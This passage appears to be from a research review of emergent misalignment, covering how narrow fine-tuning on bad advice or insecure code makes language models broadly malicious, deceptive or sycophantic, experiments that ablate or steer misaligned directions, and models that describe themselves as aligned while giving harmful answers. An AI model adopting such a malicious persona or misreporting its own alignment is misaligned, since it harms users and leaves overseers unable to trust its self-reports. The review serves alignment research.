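Suppose the odds that the assistant is a villain start at 1 to 1,000, and a villain is four times as likely as a helper to slip a security hole into someone's program. Five such examples multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, making them about even. If the user *asks* for insecure code, a helper is as likely as a villain to supply it, so the odds don't change. The numbers are invented and training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example explains why the innocent purpose made such a difference.

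The persona account also explains why there were ten features rather than one. Terrible medical advice could come from a villain, a satirist or someone who plays down every danger. Absurd advice fits the satirist best, and models trained on it did become more sarcastic. The account therefore implies that traits will rise together in a model if they go together in the characters that fit the training data, not that misalignment has a single source.

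Several findings support the account. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without any training, made the wrong answers in the bad-advice sets more probable and almost all the sets of correct answers less probable. Training the model to predict bad advice should therefore directly strengthen the feature. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. In that training, the model receives only a score for each of its own answers, so it can't have copied malice from another model's text. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or some other character instead of ChatGPT.

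The model could in principle have learned to give bad advice about cars and behave well otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment. They found that general misalignment fits the training data better and is less affected by small disturbances, so it seems to be simpler to learn.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the persona explanation on the grounds that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. In a comparison on unfiltered prompts, the correlation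 averaged −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models before fine-tuning when they were instructed to be evil.

That second average combines opposite results. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so a prompted persona doesn't behave in one characteristic way either. The main finding is harder to dismiss, although the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, and both choices make a correlation look stronger. The finding fits well with the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues could bring out only with cues from the training data. Defenders of the persona account can plausibly reply that the model learned *when* to play the villain as well as how, but this makes the account less useful for prediction unless they can also say which cues will work.

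Costa and Vicente raise a different doubt in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They compared models trained on insecure code with base models playing toxic characters. The base models gave structured answers, while the insecure-code models' answers bunched near the top of the rating scale. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent characters. If they are right, some of what looks like a malicious personality is closer to a breakdown of that ability.

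### Tracing the features to text on the web

If the models learned the bad characters in pretraining, it should be possible to find the text they learned them from. Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web pages, spread equally over 24 topics, by how strongly each activated 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The companies that made the four models have not published their training data, so the pages came from a similar public collection.

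The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, stories of domination and submission, and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features responded to pages on many subjects that shared only a mocking tone. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 pages that most activated a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, so the selected pages were evidently relevant.

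But training on the pages did not make the models malicious. Vetter and colleagues selected pages for three of the features, added a suitable question to each and tidied up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers after this training was 4.58%, in a run of Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent ones just under 10% of the time. The effect also carried over between models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.83% misaligned answers after training on new text derived from Gemma 3's feature.

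To check whether any text written by a language model would have the same effect, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write questions and answers inspired by random web pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time, compared with 10.42% for material based on the villainous pages. Across the models and training settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with material from the villainous pages as with material from random ones. Both the content and the form of the training material therefore matter.

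Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already learned to represent the villain in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only attaches this character to the role of assistant. A web page about a villain is much weaker evidence that the *assistant* is one than a question with a villainous answer. The web pages may also have failed because they read nothing like the replies a chat model has learned to give. Testing answers that people wrote themselves, in the usual format, would help distinguish these explanations.

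The ranking also can't show that such pages created the features, since text can activate a feature without having taught it. To test this, someone would have to pretrain one model with the villainous pages and another without them, then fine-tune both on the same bad advice, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

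## What happens when the shared direction is removed from a model

Adding a direction can make a model malicious, but researchers have to remove the direction to find out how much of the malice depends on it.

### How ablation works

Researchers first need a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer. They ran a misaligned model on both answers, averaged the activations over the words of each, and calculated:

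*d* = average over all questions of (activation for misaligned answer − activation for acceptable answer)

*v* = *d* / (length of *d*)

Ablation then replaces each activation *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v*. Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (10, 5):

*h·v* = 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10

(*h·v*)*v* = (6, 8)

*h* − (*h·v*)*v* = (4, −3)

After ablation, the activation has no component along *v*, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so ablating a second time would change nothing. Subtracting a fixed amount, by contrast, changes the activation each time. Subtracting 12*v* from the original activation gives (2.8, −4.6), whose component along *v* is −2, and subtracting another 12*v* moves that component to −14.

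Ablating one direction also weakens others that resemble it. The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors, *v* and *w*, is their dot product, *v·w*. It is 1 if the vectors are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If an activation lies entirely along *w*, ablating *v* reduces its component along *w* by the square of the cosine, which is 64% for a cosine of 0.8 and 9% for a cosine of 0.3. So if spite and sadism each had their own direction in a model, ablating one would remove most of the other only if the two directions were very similar.

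Researchers can remove the direction at three points. They can ablate it while a finished model runs, but the malice may return as soon as they stop. They can ablate it throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn its new task without it. Or they can edit the weights after training, so that the model no longer produces the direction.

A model has dozens of layers, and each adds something to the activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that researchers often remove the direction at every layer because later layers can otherwise add it back.

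### Removal while the model runs

Soligo and colleagues reported the most encouraging result in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one model on different sets of bad advice and extracted a direction from each copy. Nadaf (2026) reviews their figures in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in almost every layer. Ablating one model's direction at every layer lowered that model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two other models, which Soligo and colleagues had trained on other data and in other ways, removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

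This is good evidence that models with different bad habits can depend on the same direction. It doesn't show that spite and sadism within one model depend on the same direction, because the researchers measured misalignment with a single overall rate.

Haseeb and Tahir found that the similarity extends to the parts of the model that produce the direction. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, by how far each moved the activations towards the misaligned direction. The same three heads were in the top five in all three versions. If each top five had been chosen at random, the three lists would have shared about 0.001 heads on average.

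They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training and from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and a good deal of misalignment remained in all three versions.

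Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, got a less encouraging result with a larger Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in a band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left it at about 22%, so the reduction was specific to the model's own direction. But ablating a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the misalignment.

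The two studies disagree less than they seem to about how much a model depends on its own direction, because part of the gap between 9.8% and 0.25% misaligned answers probably comes from the number of layers ablated. When Soligo and colleagues ablated the direction at only one layer, 4% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.25% when they ablated it at all layers. Drake and Eberstadt's rate also fell, from 9.8% to 3.1%, when they ablated it at all layers, although the model's answers became less coherent.

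The disagreement about whether a direction works in other models matters more, and differences in training data best explain it. Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of bad advice, while the direction that failed for Drake and Eberstadt came from a model trained on code. Li and colleagues tested this explanation with the open model Olmo. The directions from versions trained on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, which means those directions were practically unrelated.

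| Misaligned model | Direction ablated | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, bad advice | Its own, at every layer | 17% | 0.25% |
| Soligo and colleagues, bad advice | Its own, at one layer | 17% | 4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, medical advice | Its own, at every layer | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, medical advice | Its own, in a band of layers | 21.4% | 9.8% |
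| Drake and Eberstadt, medical advice | Random | 21.4% | about 22% |
| Li and colleagues, medical advice | Its own | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Li and colleagues, medical advice | From a code-trained model | 4.48% | 15.28% |

In the last row, ablating the code direction more than tripled the medical model's misalignment. This is surprising because the code and medical directions have a cosine of −0.04, so the ablation should have removed far less than 1% of anything along the medical direction and had almost no effect. The code direction may also carry something that was limiting the medical model's misalignment. Whatever the reason, a developer who ablates a direction taken from the wrong model could increase misalignment.

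The direction may depend more on the form of the data than on its harmfulness. In a Qwen model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.80 between the directions from bad medical advice and from harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When they rewrote the same medical advice as computer code, the cosine between the directions from the two versions was only 0.46. The direction that bad medical advice shares with harmless tastes is therefore not obviously a direction for malice. Haseeb and Tahir likewise warn that such a direction may partly represent the content or style of the answers.

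Drake and Eberstadt doubt that even the advice-trained models share much. They calculated "whitened" cosines, which give less weight to dimensions in which all of a model's activations vary a lot, because those dimensions can make unrelated directions look alike. This correction reduced the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected cosine among the six pairs was 0.27, between code and medical advice. Directions from separate training runs on the same code reached 0.75 to 0.84, so noisy measurement alone does not explain the low values.

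But Nadaf used a different method to remove the change common to three advice-trained models and still found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. The successful transfers between advice-trained models are also hard to explain if those models share almost nothing. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the choice of correction, and ablation acts on the uncorrected activations.

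The training method could also explain some of the disagreement. Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of their medical model but took the code direction from a model with an add-on. They had no good alternative, because training all the weights on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment (0.3%, against 3.4% with the add-on). A cleaner test would use the same method to train copies of one model on medical advice, financial advice and code, then remove each copy's direction from every other copy.

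### Removal during training

Nadaf tried to prevent the malice from forming, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. To avoid creating a malicious model first, Nadaf had the ordinary model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the activations reflected how the instructions described the speaker.

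This produced four directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. A set of directions like this spans a subspace, and ablating it means subtracting the projection on each of its perpendicular directions:

*h* − (*h·v*₁)*v*₁ − (*h·v*₂)*v*₂ − …

The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by about 51% on average, while random subspaces would have overlapped by less than 0.1%. So the model seems to have had a general representation of a reckless speaker before anyone trained it to be reckless.

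Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers in any of the 83 question groups. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding increasing amounts of the subspace to a model without the bad fine-tuning raised its misalignment from zero to 45.4%.

But the bad medical advice that the model was supposed to learn also disappeared. Its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This suggests that the intervention did more than stop a narrow habit from spreading. Nadaf points out that the two results are not independent, because both come from the same alignment grades. A model that behaves well everywhere will necessarily fail to give bad advice. The model may also have lost the ability to represent any bad character, including a villain in a story. Nadaf had a test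 for that ability but did not use it on this model.

Ablating the subspace only after training, while the misaligned model ran, removed about 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%. So the malice seems to form only if this subspace is available, but much of it may then reach the output in other ways. Alternatively, ablation may be less effective at that stage.

All these results come from one model. They may not generalise widely, because emergent misalignment is inconsistent across models. A replication that Nadaf cites found that it occurred reliably in only 2 of 12 models with public weights.

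Drake and Eberstadt ablated a misaligned direction while training a model on insecure code. Broad misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% with no intervention and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code about as often as the version with the random direction ablated (8.0% against 10.4%). This result probably differs from Nadaf's because a model can learn to write security holes as a technique, whereas giving reckless advice is already part of being a reckless character.

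Subtracting a direction during training can have the opposite effect from ablating it. Drake and Eberstadt trained a smaller Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction. When tested afterward, its misalignment had risen from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Steering away from random directions lowered it to between 15.5% and 19.4%. They think training compensated for the steering by strengthening the misaligned direction. In the two-dimensional example, training would have to add 2 along *v* to get from −2 back to zero, while ablation would leave nothing to compensate for in this way.

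The same reasoning suggests that *adding* a bad direction during training could protect a model. If the added direction already pushes the model towards malice, the model itself doesn't have to become as malicious to fit the data, and researchers can stop adding the direction after training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method, called preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They obtained an "evil" vector by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be evil with its activations under instructions to be kind.

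Samyani (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, tested the method in four settings. In the two that involved emergent misalignment, one model learned from obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and another from examples of cheating to get a higher score. Adding the evil vector during training eliminated emergent misalignment in both. Subtracting it increased misalignment in the model that learned to cheat but not in the one that learned wrong answers, so the reversal that Drake and Eberstadt observed does not always happen. Without any intervention, the misalignment rates were only 1.4% and 2.6%, measured on eight questions, and a commenter rightly objected that this is too little evidence for firm conclusions.

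### Editing the weights afterwards

Nadaf tried three ways to find and remove the part of a normally trained model's weights responsible for malice, and all three failed. This would have been the most convenient solution for a developer.

One experiment tried to separate the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad author, and to ablate only the disposition. The ablation seemed to weaken the ability more than the disposition, though the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, Nadaf took the weight changes that had made a model misaligned and subtracted the part in the reckless-speaker subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.

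The remaining attempt also tested whether malice was gone or merely hidden. Nadaf edited the weights so that they would no longer write to the subspace, then steered the edited model along it with increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing malice back should have taken stronger steering than in the unedited model. But malice reappeared at the same strength, 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

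Removing the misaligned direction from a model's weights may miss most of the cause of malice. When Soligo and colleagues ablated that direction from the add-on weights instead of the activations, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. The add-on initially pushed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the misaligned one (cosine similarity 0.04), and later layers apparently turned that push into malice.

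Nadaf's three attempts all used similar methods to find the relevant weights, so they don't rule out better edits. Nadaf also found a different set of weights where the misaligned models' changes were concentrated, but did not try editing those weights after training. These tests measured malice by the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, and Nadaf did not check what the model wrote.

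*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini et al., 2026) reports much more success with an edit based on an evil vector. The edit changes the weights in each part of the model it targets so that typical inputs produce less output along the vector. It reduced a Llama model's evil score from 95.42 to 0.49 out of 100. But the same model, unedited, scored 0 in another of the paper's tests, so the high initial score presumably came from prompts that told it to be evil. Making a model refuse to play a villain on request is different from removing malice that training has put into its weights. Nadaf's test would be worth applying to this edit, to see whether steering brings the evil back as easily as before.

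### What suppression costs

An intervention is of little use if it removes malice by making the model less capable overall, so researchers often test capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Chen and Arditi (2025) report in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* that preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* suppressed evil and other unwanted traits while largely preserving MMLU scores. In the follow-up, they also added the evil vector while training on correct medical answers, which barely affected MMLU scores.

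Perin and colleagues measured the side effects of subtracting the evil vector while the same Llama model runs, and those of their own weight edit. The last column shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Evil score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95.42 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Subtracting the evil vector while running | 58.67 | 68.70 | 74.91 |
| Editing the weights | 0.49 | 68.34 | 76.72 |

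Subtracting the direction lowered the model's mathematics score by about two points and left its MMLU score unchanged, but the model remained very evil. Stronger subtraction might have made it less evil but lowered its benchmark scores more. Subtraction worked better in a Qwen model, where it reduced the evil score from 69.85 to 12.77.

Suppressing other traits can do much more damage to a model's abilities. Chen and Arditi taught a model 1,000 new facts, which also made it more likely to invent things. Subtracting a hallucination vector while the model ran brought its inventions back to the original level, but its accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%, and its MMLU score also dropped substantially. With preventative steering, accuracy on the facts was still 79%. Suppressing hallucination may have damaged recall because stating a recently learned fact and making something up involve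 similar processes inside the model, presumably more similar than those for malice and medical knowledge.

Exam scores also don't reflect some side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested vectors for hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength. But at the highest strength of the hallucination vector, one Qwen model complied with only 4.4% of a set of harmful requests, down from 72.3%, even though it still hallucinated most of the time. With the sycophancy vector, a Llama model's compliance rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues did not test an evil vector, but one could easily have similar side effects, since compliance with harmful requests is more closely related to malice than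 to hallucination.

The side effect that matters most to a developer may be that the model becomes unable to understand malice. Nadaf measured this by preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights where misaligned models' changes were concentrated. This somewhat reduced broad misalignment, but the model's score for portraying a capable bad author on demand fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Applying the same restriction to random weights left that score at 9.56. A model with this deficit might be worse at writing thrillers and, more seriously, at recognising a manipulative email or predicting what a cruel person will do next.

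### Malice removed or a good character restored

Dupré la Tour at OpenAI restored a good direction instead of suppressing a bad one. Turning up the feature most closely tied to the helpful assistant brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Dupré la Tour calls this feature protective, but describes features like the toxic persona as active drivers of misalignment, because they can push a model towards misalignment as well as away from it.

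The result could mean that the malice was gone, or that it was still there and the model had become much more likely to answer as the helpful assistant. The second reading seems more plausible. Turning up the assistant feature made answers clear, neutral and practical, while turning it down made them abstract and whimsical. The ten features that best realigned the models also included one for sad news, one for quotations in official announcements and one for legal and financial jargon. Malice is rarely expressed in these styles of writing, so a model pushed towards them could stop giving malicious answers without losing the malice.

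Other experiments suggest that losing a good character and gaining a bad one are separate changes. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved chat models back towards their state before chat training. Models trained on secure code moved back about as directly as those trained on insecure code, but they did not become misaligned. The models that became misaligned had also moved along the misaligned direction, which was nearly perpendicular to the direction back towards the pre-chat state (a cosine of about 0.04).

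Nadaf similarly found that malice can be prevented without directly altering the direction for the assistant, at least in one model. The reckless-speaker subspace overlapped considerably with that direction, so ablating the subspace might have worked by changing the assistant. Nadaf therefore made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the training, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

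Strengthening the assistant persona might still help a developer worried about both spite and sadism, because it could reduce both even if they are unrelated. But the improvement might last only as long as the model keeps acting as the assistant. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a reminder of the training data was enough to bring malice back in models that otherwise looked aligned.

Nadaf's steering test could help decide between the two readings. Researchers could turn up the assistant feature equally in a misaligned GPT-4o and an ordinary one, then add the toxic persona feature to both in small steps. If the misaligned model turned malicious with less of the toxic persona feature than the ordinary one, turning up the assistant feature had hidden its malice without removing it.

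## How many kinds of misbehaviour emergent misalignment contains

Most of the removal experiments counted all kinds of misaligned answers together, so they could not show whether some kinds remained when others disappeared. Researchers have begun to test language models the way psychologists test people, with many individuals and several measures, to find out how much a single score can explain.

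### What corresponds to a person

To copy the psychologists' method, researchers have to decide what counts as one individual. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, put the same questions to one model about 400 times and treated each set of answers as a participant. Their questionnaire on dark traits included eight statements about sadism, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". The answers of 365 people in the UK were suitable for factor analysis. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a basic check for common factors, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

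Peereboom and colleagues conclude that such traits may not exist in these models. But repeated runs of one model may differ mostly by chance, which would leave nothing for a factor to explain, just as asking one person the same questions 400 times would not reveal the dark factor.

Comparing different models avoids this problem. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 widely used models on 37 behaviours, such as staying honest under pressure and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 60.2% of it, and the second accounted for 7.8%. Only self-preservation had a negative loading on the first component, and that loading, −0.11, is too small to distinguish from zero with 24 models.

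This is weak evidence about whether the general factor can be removed. The models came from nine developers, and a developer that trains its models carefully probably works on most of the 37 behaviours at once. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. The general factor also correlated at 0.72 with a measure of the models' capability, so capability could account for about half of the factor's variance.

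Fine-tuned models make a better population, because researchers can give several models the same training and compare each one with itself before training.

### Eight behaviours in 104 fine-tuned models

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets included insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad advice on several subjects. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and measures eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the subject of its training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

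They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this by about 12 of a possible 30 percentage points. That is a shift of about 0.4, where 0 means no change and 1 means the model misbehaves every time.

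Many of the test items are harmful requests, which could themselves have provoked bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues therefore trained control models on good answers, using the same prompts as for the bad answers in 12 of the 13 cases. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad answers and −0.023 in the controls, so the bad answers caused nearly all of the change. The exception among the controls was Ministral 3 14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code.

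The table gives each model's average shift over the 13 datasets, for all eight behaviours together and for four of them.

| Model | All eight | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.462 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.223 |
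| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. This could mean that newer models resist emergent misalignment, but the training method may explain the Qwen3.8 result. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons to the models instead of their full weights. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, a different mechanism replaces ordinary attention in carrying information between words, and the add-ons did not modify it. Fine-tuning may therefore have had less influence on this model than on the others. Training all of its weights would show whether it is resistant.

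Gemma 4 is more relevant to whether malevolence is a single factor, because its deception shifted by 0.425, more than that of Qwen3 8B or Qwen3 32B, while its other behaviours hardly changed. A developer who tested it only for hostility to humans would have missed most of the effect of fine-tuning.

### What a single rate leaves out

Most studies of emergent misalignment report the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. Domingues and colleagues calculated this rate for all 104 models and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift in the EMERGE results. A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the size of the gaps. The eight questions are therefore a good guide to how misaligned a model has become overall.

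They are a much poorer guide to how it has gone wrong. The rate left 40.5% of the variance in the models' profiles unexplained, and a longer set of 56 questions still left 35.8%. It accounted for 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment and 76% in abusive content, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception.

Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, in 68% the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. In the median pair, the largest difference was 0.28, four times what the choice of test items alone would produce. Some harmful changes did not show up in the standard rate. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but the insecure-code models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination and the mathematics models by 0.31 on deception.

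These results extend the misalignment profiles of Wang and colleagues to many more models. Like those profiles, they are weaker evidence against one factor of *malevolence*, because deception accounts for much of the disagreement. The deception items press a model to deny a fact it knows or has just read. A model may give in because it is too compliant, without wishing anyone harm, and the original models already gave in 40% to 70% of the time. The two most openly hostile behaviours, abusive content and anti-human sentiment, followed the single rate closely.

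### How the models compare with people

Domingues and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the eight shifts. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours loaded on it in the same direction. The second component (9.8%) was mostly deception, and the third (4.1%) was mostly help with weapons of mass destruction.

They summarised the result as an effective number of dimensions, also called the participation ratio:

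effective dimensions = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all the components)

One divided by the sum of the squared shares would be 8 if eight components had equal shares, since 1 / (8 × 0.125²) = 8, and 1 if one component had everything. Here the first component's squared share is 0.60 and the other seven add only about 0.01, which gives 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6 (the published value is 1.63). When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels to break any real connection between the behaviours, they got 7.38.

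The 77.5% is close to the human figure only by coincidence. Moshagen and colleagues found that D accounted for 78% of the common variance in their larger set of statements, but that figure excludes random error, which the model figure includes. With error included, one factor accounted for only 27% of the variance in people's answers to single statements, though each EMERGE score combines the answers to many items and so contains much less error than a single answer.

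Correlations between whole traits give a somewhat fairer comparison. If *k* measures all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. For eight measures, a share of 77.5% requires a correlation of 0.74. That equals the correlation between spitefulness and psychopathy in the figures Althaus quoted, and exceeds the 0.59 between spitefulness and sadism. By this standard, misbehaviours correlate in fine-tuned models at least as strongly as dark traits do in people.

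Even this comparison is loose, partly because EMERGE has no scale for spite or sadism. Its anti-human items test whether the model agrees with statements about gaining power or escaping human oversight, and many of its abuse items are requests for insults. Writing an insult on request doesn't require wanting anyone to suffer or be frustrated. The human figures also come from self-reports, while two other language models graded the EMERGE answers.

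The 104 models are 13 versions each of only eight models, which belong to four families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral. Models in one family usually share much of their design and training data, so they may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to how misbehaviour is organised in general.

More importantly, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before the analysis. This removed any tendency of different datasets, such as legal advice and mathematics, to produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The remaining variation is mostly between models given the same training, and some models are much easier to corrupt than others. Ministral's average shift was more than seven times Gemma 4's. If a doctor gave people different amounts of alcohol, slurred speech and poor balance would vary together because the dose varied. The doctor could not infer from that correlation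 whether exercises to improve balance would also improve speech. The large first component may likewise measure how strongly fine-tuning affected each model.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Most research on D relies on people admitting in anonymous questionnaires to traits such as enjoying cruelty. Misaligned models sometimes make similar admissions. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil, where 0 is the aligned end and 1 the misaligned end. The average rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.38 after training on insecure code and 0.67 after training on wrong answers to trivia questions.

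In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's description of itself can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each copy 350 questions about dangerous advice, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. They also showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

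| Training data | Harmful answers (worst of ten attempts) | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The same split appeared when they showed each model its own answer next to an invented one with the opposite tone and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

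The figures for harmful answers are high partly because the researchers kept the worst of ten attempts at each question. The inverted models also rated themselves as less aligned than the original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04. Still, a developer who relied on models' self-ratings could approve the security model, which gave harmful answers at least as often as any of the coherent models.

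This complicates the persona account. If bad advice simply selected a villain from the characters a model has learned, the model should adopt the villain's self-image as well as his behaviour. Defenders of the account could plausibly answer that crooked lawyers who think themselves honest are familiar characters too. But nobody has yet explained why bad legal advice would select such a character and bad financial advice would not.

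Weckauff and colleagues also found that, in every model's activations, the direction for giving harmful answers was almost perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned. They suggest that models represent the two independently. The angle alone is not strong evidence for this, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the two sets of activations came from quite different tasks. The suggestion gets some further support from a classifier trained to detect harmful answers, which could not reliably detect when a model was describing itself as misaligned.

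In the more informative comparison, between models, the medical model's direction for harmful answers had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models. These models describe themselves in opposite ways but seem to represent harmful behaviour similarly, so harmful behaviour may be fairly unified across them even though self-description is not part of it.

### Whether characters break down

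The studies so far assume that a misaligned model still has a definite character, even if the character is a hypocrite. Costa and Vicente suspect that fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to represent characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, they tested this by having models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times as each character.

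They used two measures. Susceptibility (*S*) is the standard deviation between the characters' average ratings of a statement, averaged over all the statements. Robustness (*R*) reflects how consistently a character answers when asked the same thing again:

*R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings)

If repeated ratings typically vary by 0.25 points, *R* is 4. If they vary by a whole point, *R* falls by 75%, to 1.

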